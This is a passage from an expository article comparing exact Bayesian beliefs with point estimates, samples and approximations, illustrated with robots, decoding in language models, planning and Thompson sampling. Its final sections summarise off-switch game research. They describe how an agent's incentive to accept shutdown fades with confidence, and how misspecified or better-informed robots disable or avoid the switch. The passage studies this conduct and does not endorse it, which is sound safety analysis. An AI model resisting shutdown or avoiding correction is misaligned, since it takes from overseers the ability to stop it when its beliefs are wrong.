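The MAP estimate of a continuous variable also depends on how we parameterize it. Suppose an engineer tests a new sensor four times beside a door and gets one "door" reading. With a flat prior, the posterior for the sensor's hit rate θ is a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 4. Its density is proportional to θ(1 − θ)³ and peaks at θ = 0.25.

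The engineer could equally well describe the sensor by its log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). A density is probability per unit of the scale, and the same small step in θ covers a different distance in log-odds at different values of θ. To convert the density to log-odds, we multiply it by θ(1 − θ), which gives θ²(1 − θ)⁴, with a peak at θ = 1/3. The data and the engineer's beliefs are the same, but the most probable hit rate has changed from 25% to 33%.

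The median is 0.314 on both scales, because stretching the axis leaves half of the probability below it. The mean is 0.333 for θ, but the mean of the log-odds corresponds to a hit rate of 0.303. Squared error in θ and squared error in log-odds are different loss functions, so choosing the loss function also determines which mean to use. The same applies to the MAP estimate, since a tolerance of 0.01 in θ is different from a tolerance of 0.01 in log-odds. However, people often compute a MAP estimate without having a particular tolerance in mind.

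The MAP estimate can also depend on how the corridor is divided into cells. If a map-maker splits cell 2 in half, each half has a posterior probability of 0.20. The MAP estimate then moves to cell 8, which still has 0.267.

The Laplace approximation has the same dependence because it is centred on the peak. For the sensor with four "door" readings in five trials, it was centred on 0.8 and put 13% of its probability on impossible hit rates above one. When fitted in log-odds, it is centred on 0.714, the exact posterior mean, and puts no probability on impossible values.

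### Why the most probable value can be untypical

With many variables, the peak of a distribution can be very different from the samples drawn from it. For example, if 1,000 independent variables each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin, where all the variables are zero. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45. Samples therefore lie about 32 units from the origin, nearly all of them between 29 and 34.

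This happens because there is much more space far from the origin than near it. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, while the density falls as e^(−r²/2), so their product is largest when r is about 31.6. If the variables were deviations from normal temperature at 1,000 independent weather stations, the most probable map would show every station at exactly its normal temperature, but no such day would ever occur.

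The origin is still the best guess for minimizing expected squared error, because it is the mean. Its expected squared error is 1,000, compared with 2,000 for a guess drawn at random from the distribution. But it gives badly wrong answers to questions about the variables as a group, such as how many stations will be unusually hot.

The same is true of sequences. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about seven times as probable as any one sequence with 51 heads, but there are about 10²⁹ sequences with 51 heads.

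### Machine translation and the empty sentence

A language model gives a probability to every possible text, and a system that uses one must decide which text to produce. The text is an output, not a hidden variable, but choosing the most probable text raises the same problem, and researchers call this choice MAP decoding too.

Translation systems in the late 2010s usually looked for the most probable translation with beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps a fixed number of the most probable beginnings at each step. This method can miss the most probable sentence. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search. Adding a word can only lower a sentence's probability, so the search can abandon any beginning that is already less probable than a complete sentence it has found. When Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 sentences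 for translation from English to German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

Beam search with ten partial translations missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, yet its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The most probable translations, found by exact search, scored 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model failed to account for whether a translation covers the meaning of the original.

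Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on choosing the most probable output. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from translation models for three language pairs. For sentences where the empty translation appeared at all, it appeared on average 1.2 times in 1,000. The models rarely produced it, but they spread the remaining probability over so many translations that few were more probable than the empty one. For example, if 10,000 equally good translations share 99.9% of the probability, each has about 0.01%, and an empty translation with the remaining 0.1% is ten times as probable as any of them.

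Eikema and Aziz tested an alternative called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system draws samples and chooses the one that is, on average, most similar to the others. An empty sentence resembles almost none of the others, so it loses. MAP decoding is the special case in which only an exact match counts as similar, which is the loss function that treats all wrong guesses alike. With 30 samples, the new rule scored 26.0 against 24.3 for beam search on test texts that paired English with Nepali or Sinhala, for which little training data existed. For English and German it did worse, 34.4 against 37.1. (These scores use METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations.)

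Later work found the same problem in general language models. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Most of LLaMA's non-empty results were answers to factual questions with one correct answer. Open-ended questions gave empty results more often because they have many good responses, each with little probability.

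Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts. A model that learned this distribution exactly would give each bad text far more probability than any good abstract, though its samples would almost never include a bad text. The most probable output can also be better than a typical sample. If the training data are 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a random spelling mistake, a sample has ten mistakes on average, while the most probable story has none.

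The most probable text can be good once the search excludes bad outputs. When Yoshida and colleagues searched only among outputs of a given length, the most probable ones were nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient. They could do this only for outputs of up to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). Stahlberg and Byrne's results fit this finding. On a subset of their sentences, exact search restricted to the length of the beam-search translation scored 37.0, the same as beam search.

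*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) reports that developers of chat systems have largely abandoned beam search and now draw words at random, usually after removing the least probable ones. If a continuation is right in 45% of contexts, a system that always produces it uses it too often. But *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports that greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step, is still widely used. Greedy decoding may not find the most probable text. Suppose one first word has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, and another has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Greedy decoding chooses the more probable word and produces a text of probability 0.06, although the other word leads to a text of probability 0.4.

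### Certainty equivalence

In some problems, a system can do as well as possible by treating its best guess as the truth. Economists and engineers call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon described it in 1956, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, gave conditions under which the best first action in a long plan is the same as it would be if every unknown equalled its mean. The standard version requires linear dynamics, a cost function that is quadratic in the state and the action, and additive noise that does not depend on the action.

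We can see why with the robot in the open hall, whose position had a mean of 7.4 metres and a variance of 0.08. Suppose that a charger is at 9.4 metres and that the robot drives a distance u, with wheel noise of variance 0.1. Its cost is the squared distance from the charger after the drive, plus 0.25u² for energy. The expected cost is

(2 − u)² + 0.08 + 0.1 + 0.25u²

The two variances don't depend on u, so they don't affect which u is best. The best drive is 1.6 metres, with an expected cost of 0.98. If the variance of the robot's position were 0.8 instead, the expected cost would rise to 1.70, but the best drive would still be 1.6 metres.

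The same argument works over many steps. In the Kalman filter, the variance doesn't depend on the distance driven or the measurements, so the robot's actions can't change how uncertain it will be. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically on a problem with one state variable. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3 doesn't change the best rule for acting, although the expected cost grows with the noise variance.

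The theorem requires the mean, not just any best guess, and the robot still has to keep the mean up to date. The Kalman filter does this using a gain that depends on the variance. If the noise levels stay constant, the gain settles at a constant value, which is 0.618 when the wheel noise and the range-finder noise both have a variance of 0.1. From then on, the robot can store the gain as a fixed setting and carry forward only the mean. This is the best case for a point estimate, because the mean is all the robot needs to remember and to act on.

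### Which assumptions fail in practice

The mean is enough to predict the next mean when the dynamics are linear, but walls make motion nonlinear. When the corridor robot rolls three cells to the left from a mean position of 4.65, its new mean would be 1.65 without the wall. It is actually 2.65, because a robot that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 stops at the wall. The starting mean alone isn't enough to calculate this.

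Acting on the mean can be a poor choice when the cost is not quadratic. Suppose the robot has to stop near the top of a staircase, and its stopping position has a standard deviation of 0.28 metres. Each metre it aims short costs 1, and falling costs 100. If it treated the mean as exact, it would aim for the edge and fall half the time. The best plan is to aim 0.89 metres short, or 1.65 metres short if the standard deviation doubles. The course notes *Certainty equivalence* include a case in which the unknown is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0, a value it never takes, and acting on the mean costs 2.96 when the minimum is 1.

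*Additive noise.* In 1967 the economist William Brainard studied policy-makers who are unsure how strongly their actions affect the economy. The robot's equivalent is a command to drive u metres that moves it bu metres, where b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The variance of the distance driven is then 0.25u², so larger movements create more uncertainty. With no energy cost, a robot that ignored this would choose a command of 2 metres, the distance to the charger, but the best command is 1.6 metres. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) studies policy-makers who estimate several such effects from noisy data. It finds that plugging in the point estimates can lead to very large losses, while a more cautious rule has a bounded expected loss. In an application to monetary policy, the cautious rule did almost as well as plugging in the estimates when the data were informative.

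Uncertain effects don't always change the best policy, however. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes problems in which the optimal cost is linear in the state. The expected value of a linear function depends only on the mean of its input, so replacing each random coefficient with its mean leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Actions that don't affect what the system learns.* Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse showed that, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds if the system's actions cannot change the uncertainty of its later estimates. They also argued that it holds only in that case, but Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a counterexample. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example where the condition fails because a sensor is noisier in some places.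 The noise variance is 1 + x² at position x, and the predicted position has a variance of 2. The next measurement reduces that variance to 0.67 if the system stays at 0, but only to 1.43 if it moves to 2.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a system that can learn about an unknown multiplier θ only by acting, because each observation is θu plus noise, where u is the action. If u = 0, the system learns nothing about θ. If θ and the noise each have variance 1, setting u = 2 reduces the variance of θ to 0.2. Acting on the best guess of θ is generally not optimal here because it ignores the value of what an action would reveal. They show that it can still be optimal at a particular step if the expected future loss happens not to depend on the action.

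The theorem also assumes that the system's model is right. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show that part of the result holds without this assumption. A decision-maker who wants protection against errors in the model can still plan as if the future were known and then substitute forecasts, changing only how those forecasts are made.

### When a tracker has kept only one guess

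A point tracker stores only its current best guess and updates it with each new piece of evidence. Suppose it stores "cell 2" after the first "door" reading in the corridor, and the robot then rolls three cells to the left. A robot starting from cell 2 would hit the wall and set off the bumper, but the bumper stays silent. Under the stored guess, silence has a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The full model gave silence a probability of 0.5, so the tracker will run into this contradiction half the time.

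The tracker has no good way to continue. If it ignores the bumper, its estimate is that the robot has hit the wall, which the silence rules out. If it makes the smallest correction that fits the silence, its estimate is that the robot started in cell 4 and is now in cell 1, which has an exact probability of 0.10. If it starts again from the prior and uses only the silent bumper, cells 1 and 2 are most likely, at 0.1875 each, and cell 5 gets 0.125. The exact posterior gives cell 5 a probability of 0.533, because it still reflects the "door" reading and the possibility that the robot was at cell 8. The tracker could recover that possibility by storing every past reading and recomputing, but its memory use would then grow with time, unlike that of the belief state.

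A tracker can also keep a wrong guess when no reading rules it out. Suppose it allows for error by giving its guess, cell 2, a probability of 99% and cell 8 the other 1%. It then gets a series of readings that are each four times as likely at cell 8 as at cell 2. The tracker needs four of these readings before cell 8 becomes more likely, whereas one would be enough if it had started from the exact probabilities of 0.40 for cell 2 and 0.267 for cell 8.

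Keeping even one alternative helps a great deal. A robot that stored cells 2 and 8, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, would drop cell 2 when the bumper stayed silent and correctly guess cell 5. However, it would give cell 5 a probability of 1, when the exact probability is only 0.533.

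## How does each representation make an agent behave?

The four representations lead to different actions once the robot's choices have consequences. Suppose the corridor robot has just made its single "door" reading. It can enter where it stands, for a reward of 10 at cell 2, −20 at cell 8 and 0 in any other cell. It can stay, for a reward of 0. Or it can read a sign that names its cell, for a reward of −2, and then enter or stay.

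With the exact posterior, the robot reads the sign before deciding whether to enter. Entering straight away is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.267 × 20 = −1.33. If the robot reads the sign first, it enters only when the sign names cell 2, which is worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = +2.0.

A robot with the bell curve gives cell 2 a probability of 0.100 and cell 8 a probability of 0.078. It calculates that entering is worth −0.56 and reading the sign −1.0, so it stays. A robot with only the MAP estimate gives cell 2 a probability of 1. It calculates that entering is worth 10 and reading the sign 8, so it enters.

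A robot that draws one sample enters if the sample is cell 2, which happens 40% of the time, and otherwise stays. A robot that draws five samples averages over them to estimate each payoff. It enters if at least one sample is at cell 2 and none is at cell 8. It reads the sign if at least two are at cell 2 and at least one is at cell 8. Otherwise it stays, including in ties.

| Agent | Enters | Reads the sign | Stays | True expected payoff |
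|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0% | 100% | 0% | +2.00 |
| Five samples | 21% | 48% | 31% | +0.68 |
| Bell curve | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| One sample | 40% | 0% | 60% | −0.53 |
| MAP estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% | −1.33 |

With 20 samples the robot reads the sign about 88% of the time, and with 100 samples more than 99.9% of the time.

The MAP agent and the one-sample agent never read the sign because reading it is not the best choice in any single cell. In cell 2 it is better to enter immediately, and in every other cell it is better to stay and save the 2. Reading the sign is worthwhile only for a robot that considers several cells at once.

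### What information is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before acting. A free sign would raise the robot's expected payoff from 0, the best it can expect without the sign, to 4.0, so the sign is worth 4.0. An exact agent would give up any amount of payoff below 4.0 to read it. The bell-curve agent values the sign at only 1.0 because it assigns cell 2 a low probability.

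Information has value only if it might change what the agent does. A second reading from the same spot would be worth nothing, because the robot should stay whether the result is "door" or "no door". Another "door" reading wouldn't help tell the two doors apart, and entering would still lose money on average.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the result in this form:

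Σ_E p(E) max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f]

On the left side, the agent learns which of several possible facts E is true and then picks the best action f. On the right side, it picks an action before learning which fact is true. In the corridor, the left side is 4.0 and the right side is 0. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected payoff and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that many actions both earn rewards and provide information. If driving carried no penalty, the robot wouldn't need the sign. It could drive left until its bumper signalled the wall, then move one cell right, where it would be certain it was at cell 2 and could collect the reward of 10. An agent with an exact belief state doesn't need a separate rule for when to explore, because its calculation of expected reward already includes the benefit of a better belief later.

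An agent may need several observations when its evidence is less reliable than the sign. In the tiger problem, a standard example in MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023), a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one roar from the left, opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second roar from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to 6.7. Listening once and then opening a door has a total expected reward of −7.5, which is worse than listening twice and never opening one.

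### Signatures of each representation

If the sign is out of order, the safe choice is to stay. In that case the five-sample agent enters 36% of the time, up from 21%, because it also risks entering when, for example, three of its samples are at cell 2 and one is at cell 8.

If the penalty at cell 8 falls from 20 to 4, entering is worth 2.93 and reading the sign is still worth 2.0, so the exact agent switches to entering. The MAP agent enters whether the penalty is 4 or 4,000, because it gives cell 8 no weight. The one-sample agent doesn't respond to the change either, because it avoids cell 8 at any penalty if it drew that cell and ignores cell 8 if it drew another one.

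The agents also differ in how they recover from a surprise, such as the silent bumper after the robot rolled three cells to the left. The agent that uses the bell curve gave silence a probability of 0.70, so it can continue without a contradiction. However, it then gives cell 5 a probability of only 0.11 instead of 0.533.

| Agent | Pays for information | Sign out of order | Repeats with the same evidence | After the silent bumper | Penalty at cell 8 falls to 4 |
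|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Up to 4.0 | Stays | Same choice | Gives cell 5 the correct 0.533 | Switches to entering |
| Bell curve | Up to 1.0 | Stays | Same choice | Gives cell 5 only 0.11 | Switches to entering |
| Five samples | 48% of the time at a price of 2 | Enters 36% of the time | Choice varies | Rules out cell 5 in 21% of cases | Enters 83% of the time |
| One sample | Never | Enters 40% of the time | Choice varies | Contradiction half the time | No change |
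| MAP estimate | Never | Enters | Same choice | Contradiction | No change |

The variation in the fourth column occurs only if the agent draws fresh samples each time. People's choices also vary when they face the same evidence repeatedly, which is one reason some researchers suspect that people sample. Adding random errors to an exact agent would make its choices vary too, so variation alone is weak evidence of sampling. Variation that depends on the posterior is stronger evidence, for example if the agent enters more often when cell 2 is more likely.

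The table also shows that a poor representation doesn't always lead to a poor choice. When the penalty is 4, the exact agent, the bell-curve agent and the MAP agent all enter, so you couldn't tell them apart from this case alone.

### Planning shortcuts

A system can represent its uncertainty well and still ignore much of it when choosing actions. According to *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, a thesis on robot navigation, most robots estimate their position with a full probability distribution, but their control programs often act as if a single position, such as the most likely one, were correct. This can cause serious errors when the uncertainty is large.

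This shortcut is called the most-likely-state method. The system works out the best action for each state as if it could see the state, then takes the action for the most probable state. In the corridor it behaves like the MAP agent, even if the robot stores all ten probabilities. In the tiger problem it opens a door immediately and loses 45 on average, because listening is never the best action when the tiger's location is known. The method is optimal where certainty equivalence holds and the noise follows a bell curve, since the most likely state is then the mean.

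QMDP uses the whole belief, but only for one step. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it as a cheap way to act in large problems. It chooses

argmax_a Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting with full knowledge of the state. The method therefore assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is.

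If the corridor robot can choose again after staying, QMDP values staying at 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 because it assumes the robot will know the cell by the next step. It values reading the sign at 2.0, because reading subtracts 2 from the reward and, under that assumption, adds no useful information. The robot therefore stays, learns nothing and makes the same choice again. It receives 0 reward forever, although QMDP's estimate remains 4.0. If staying ended the task, QMDP would choose to read the sign, but only because its assumption that every action reveals the cell is true of that action.

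QMDP can avoid risky actions. In the tiger problem it listens at first, because opening a door might bring a reward of −100. But it would be equally willing to wait without listening if the reward were the same. The MIT notes describe another problem, in which one arm of a T-junction is worth +100 and the other −100, and a map elsewhere shows which is which. A robot that uses QMDP has no reason to fetch the map.

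Another shortcut assumes that the most likely observation will occur. It plans with beliefs rather than states, so it can seek information. In the corridor, the sign is most likely to name cell 2, so an agent using this method expects a reward of 10 after reading it. The agent would give up almost 10 to read a sign that is worth 4. It must also replan whenever a different observation occurs.

### Thompson sampling

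The one-sample agent does badly in the corridor because it gets only one chance. When an agent chooses repeatedly, the same behaviour is a reasonable strategy called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, updates the posterior with the result and draws again.

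In a simple bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Button A pays 1 half of the time. Button B pays 1 either 80% of the time or 10% of the time, and both versions are equally likely. B pays 0.45 on average, so an agent that always picks the button with the higher expected payoff only presses A and never learns about B. An agent that uses Thompson sampling presses B half the time at first. If B pays, the probability that it is the good version rises to 0.89, and the agent presses it more often. If B doesn't pay, the probability falls to 0.18. Over hundreds of presses, the agent settles on the better button.

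With few presses left, Thompson sampling explores too much. An exact agent with two presses left tries B first, because it can press B again if B succeeds, and expects a total of 1.05. With one press left it presses A, because the information from trying B could not improve any later choice. Thompson sampling presses B half the time in both cases. Over two presses it averages 0.99, slightly less than the 1.00 from pressing A twice.

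Thompson sampling also can't plan a search. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robot looking for a hidden goal in a grid of squares. An exact agent sweeps through the possible squares along an efficient route. Thompson sampling picks one possible square, takes the shortest path there, finds nothing and picks another, perhaps on the opposite side of the grid, so it crosses the same squares repeatedly. However, it is much easier to compute, because it plans for a single known environment instead of planning over all possible beliefs about the environment.

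### What trained agents learn to do

The agents so far follow hand-written rules, but a neural network can also learn to handle uncertainty through meta-training. It is trained on many tasks drawn from a distribution and must use its memory to adapt to each one. If training maximises the average reward over these tasks, the best possible network behaves like an exact Bayesian agent whose prior is the task distribution.

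In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close real networks come to optimal behaviour on 14 tasks for which they could calculate it. In ten of the tasks, the network had to predict the next observation, such as the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were bandits with two options. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the unknown quantities changed from one episode to the next. The researchers trained ten networks with recurrent memory on each task.

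In every task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agent. In the plotted examples, they did so for 30 steps, although training episodes had only 20.

The researchers also compared the networks' internal states with those of the exact agent, which in a bandit task needs only to count each option's successes and failures. They fitted a map from each system's states to the other's. When they mapped a network's states onto the exact agent's, the resulting states reproduced the network's outputs well. The reverse map was less accurate, probably because the networks remembered more than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the exact agent in the same state but might put a network in two different states. In the bandit tasks, untrained networks also matched the exact agent's states fairly well, so for those tasks the match in behaviour is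 stronger evidence than the match in states.

These results apply to small tasks drawn from the training distribution. A network that learns optimal behaviour for one distribution may be badly wrong about tasks from another. Optimal behaviour in this sense also ignores risk, because it maximises the average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified meta-training to produce agents that were sensitive to risk and acted differently in situations they knew little about. An agent's caution therefore depends on its objective as well as its belief.

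#### Acting on a belief or on one sample

VariBAD gives an agent an explicit parametric summary. One network reads the agent's history and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over a few hidden numbers that describe the current task. Training makes these numbers useful for predicting rewards and movements in the whole episode, including the part that hasn't happened yet. A second network takes the mean and standard deviation among its inputs and chooses actions, so the agent can act differently when it is unsure.

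Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a five-by-five grid. The goal was equally likely to be on any square except those near the start. The agent received a reward of -0.1 for each step off the goal and 1 for each step on it. Each episode lasted 15 steps, after which the agent returned to the start. From the second episode onwards, the agent with the exact posterior did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode, and posterior sampling needed six episodes. Once VariBAD found the goal, the variance of its belief dropped almost to zero.

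In four simulated walking and running tasks, the agent didn't know, for example, which direction would earn a reward. Only VariBAD and RL², a recurrent network with no explicit belief, adapted within the first episode. PEARL, which acts on samples from a learned posterior, performed well only from the third episode.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the representations, because PEARL was not designed for high reward in the first episode and used a different learning algorithm. RL² also adapted quickly without being given a distribution, although it did worse than VariBAD on one of the tasks and its learning was slower and less stable.

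#### Uncertainty that appears only in new environments

An agent may need to act under uncertainty even if it can see everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trains, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map. The map shows where the otters are, but the robot's limited training has left it unsure how to read it.

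One experiment turned a standard image-labelling task into a game. The agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right or the episode ends. An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm gave the same guess every time it saw the same picture. This did no harm on training images, but on a new image the agent either succeeded at once or repeated the same mistake until the episode ended. Guessing at random after the first error worked better, and so did eliminating wrong labels one at a time.

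Suppose an image is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent that rules out labels it has tried guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", and averages 0.2 wrong guesses. An agent that always guesses "shirt" has a 20% chance of never finishing. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. If it guessed in proportion to the posterior, it would average 1.0.

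Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for a new environment may include actions that are not the best in any environment the agent considers possible. Reading the corridor's sign is one such action. A policy optimal for one plausible environment, or even for many, can do arbitrarily badly on average.

They also built a method that uses samples to approximate the posterior over environments. It trains four policies, each on a random resample of the training levels, and penalises them for disagreeing with their combination. With 200 training levels per game, it clearly beat a standard algorithm on new levels of three video games and matched it on a fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm's score on new mazes fell during training to below the untrained policy's. The new method avoided this decline. In tests of the method's components, four separately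 trained policies with no penalty did better than the standard algorithm but not as well as the full method.

### Exploration by language-model agents

A language model can play a bandit game through text by reading its past choices and payoffs in the prompt and naming its next choice, while its weights stay fixed. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares such agents with Thompson sampling and with a rule that picks the option whose payoff could plausibly be highest. It uses one prompt that only states the goal and another that tells the model to explore. The difference matters because a model that explores only when told to may represent the relevant uncertainty but not use it otherwise.

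*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of language-model agents on bandits and simple games. The agents explored poorly, partly because they favoured frequent options and settled too readily on whatever looked best so far. They also failed to act effectively on knowledge the model already had.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the names of options also bias how language models explore, through the models' prior associations with words. It measures how many options the model tries, how often it switches and how much reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. These measures don't separate deliberate exploration from random switching, repetition of earlier choices or attraction to a name. Preferring an option with a promising name would be correct for an agent whose prior gave such names higher payoffs, and is a mistake only where names carry no information.

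### The off-switch game

The value of information also affects whether an agent lets someone stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure of U, the value of a proposed action to that person. The robot can act immediately and earn U, switch itself off and earn 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human who knows U allows the action exactly when U is not negative.

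Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. If the robot defers, the human blocks the action in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The robot therefore gains 1.8 on average by leaving its off switch working. The human's decision gives the robot useful information, as the sign did for the corridor robot, but this robot loses nothing by getting it.

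If the robot is certain that the action is worth +1, it gains nothing by deferring, because acting and deferring are both worth 1.0. The outcome therefore depends on how the robot represents its uncertainty.

| What the robot keeps about U | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distribution | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.37 | 1.37 |
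| Mean only (+1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| MAP estimate (+4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Researchers often replace uncertain rewards with their mean, which is usually harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the agent can't learn anything more about the rewards. Here the agent can learn from the human's response, so the mean isn't enough.

The gain also depends on how reliable the human is. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 2.8 − 4.6e to the uncertain robot, so it should still defer unless the human is wrong more than 39% of the time. The robot that is certain of +1 should not defer if there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to school should not offer the child an off switch.

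When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to U. C is the event that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. The robot gains more by deferring when it is more uncertain and the human's decisions depend more on U. It gains less when it thinks the stakes are high on one side and the human is likely to overrule it.

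In simulations, the robot was most useful when its variance equalled that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value of its work, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When the incentive to defer disappears

The robot's incentive to defer weakens as it learns. If further evidence raises the probability of +4 from 0.7 to 0.99, acting is worth 3.90 and deferring is worth 3.96, so the gain from deferring falls from 1.8 to 0.06. If the human errs more than about 1.5% of the time, deferring becomes the worse choice. The robot loses little by acting alone if its belief is right, but the off switch is meant to protect people when that belief is wrong.

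Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An agent that expects to be well informed later may therefore resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of the harm a mistaken model can cause. A human's preferences depend on an unknown θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This robot prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. In half of those cases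 θ is 1, and the action is worth −50 to the human. This outcome alone lowers the average result by 2.5, and the best possible result in the remaining cases is 2, so the average is negative.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but it interprets the human's instructions with the wrong reward function, so its posterior over θ is wrong too. More evidence doesn't correct this, because the robot assigns zero probability to its reward function being wrong. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can get an average result of 0.9. Even this fails if the robot avoids situations in which the human can give the command. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified component rather than on a correct prior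 and a correct reward function.

Neth adds two objections that apply even without a programming error. First, the theorem about free information assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so a realistic agent will only approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of failing to update correctly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse it, because evidence can be misleading. Second, the robot may misunderstand the human. If it sometimes hears "no" when the human said "yes", a confident robot may do better to act without asking.

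*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty does not guarantee this when the robot knows things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that a robot that wants to help a rational human then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can even make the robot defer less often.

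## What do people and their neurons appear to use?

Some psychologists infer from the variability of people's judgments that people reason from samples. Others reply that a few summary numbers would explain the same behaviour. Neuroscientists similarly debate whether patterns of neural activity correspond to parameters or samples.

### Predictions by crowds and by individuals

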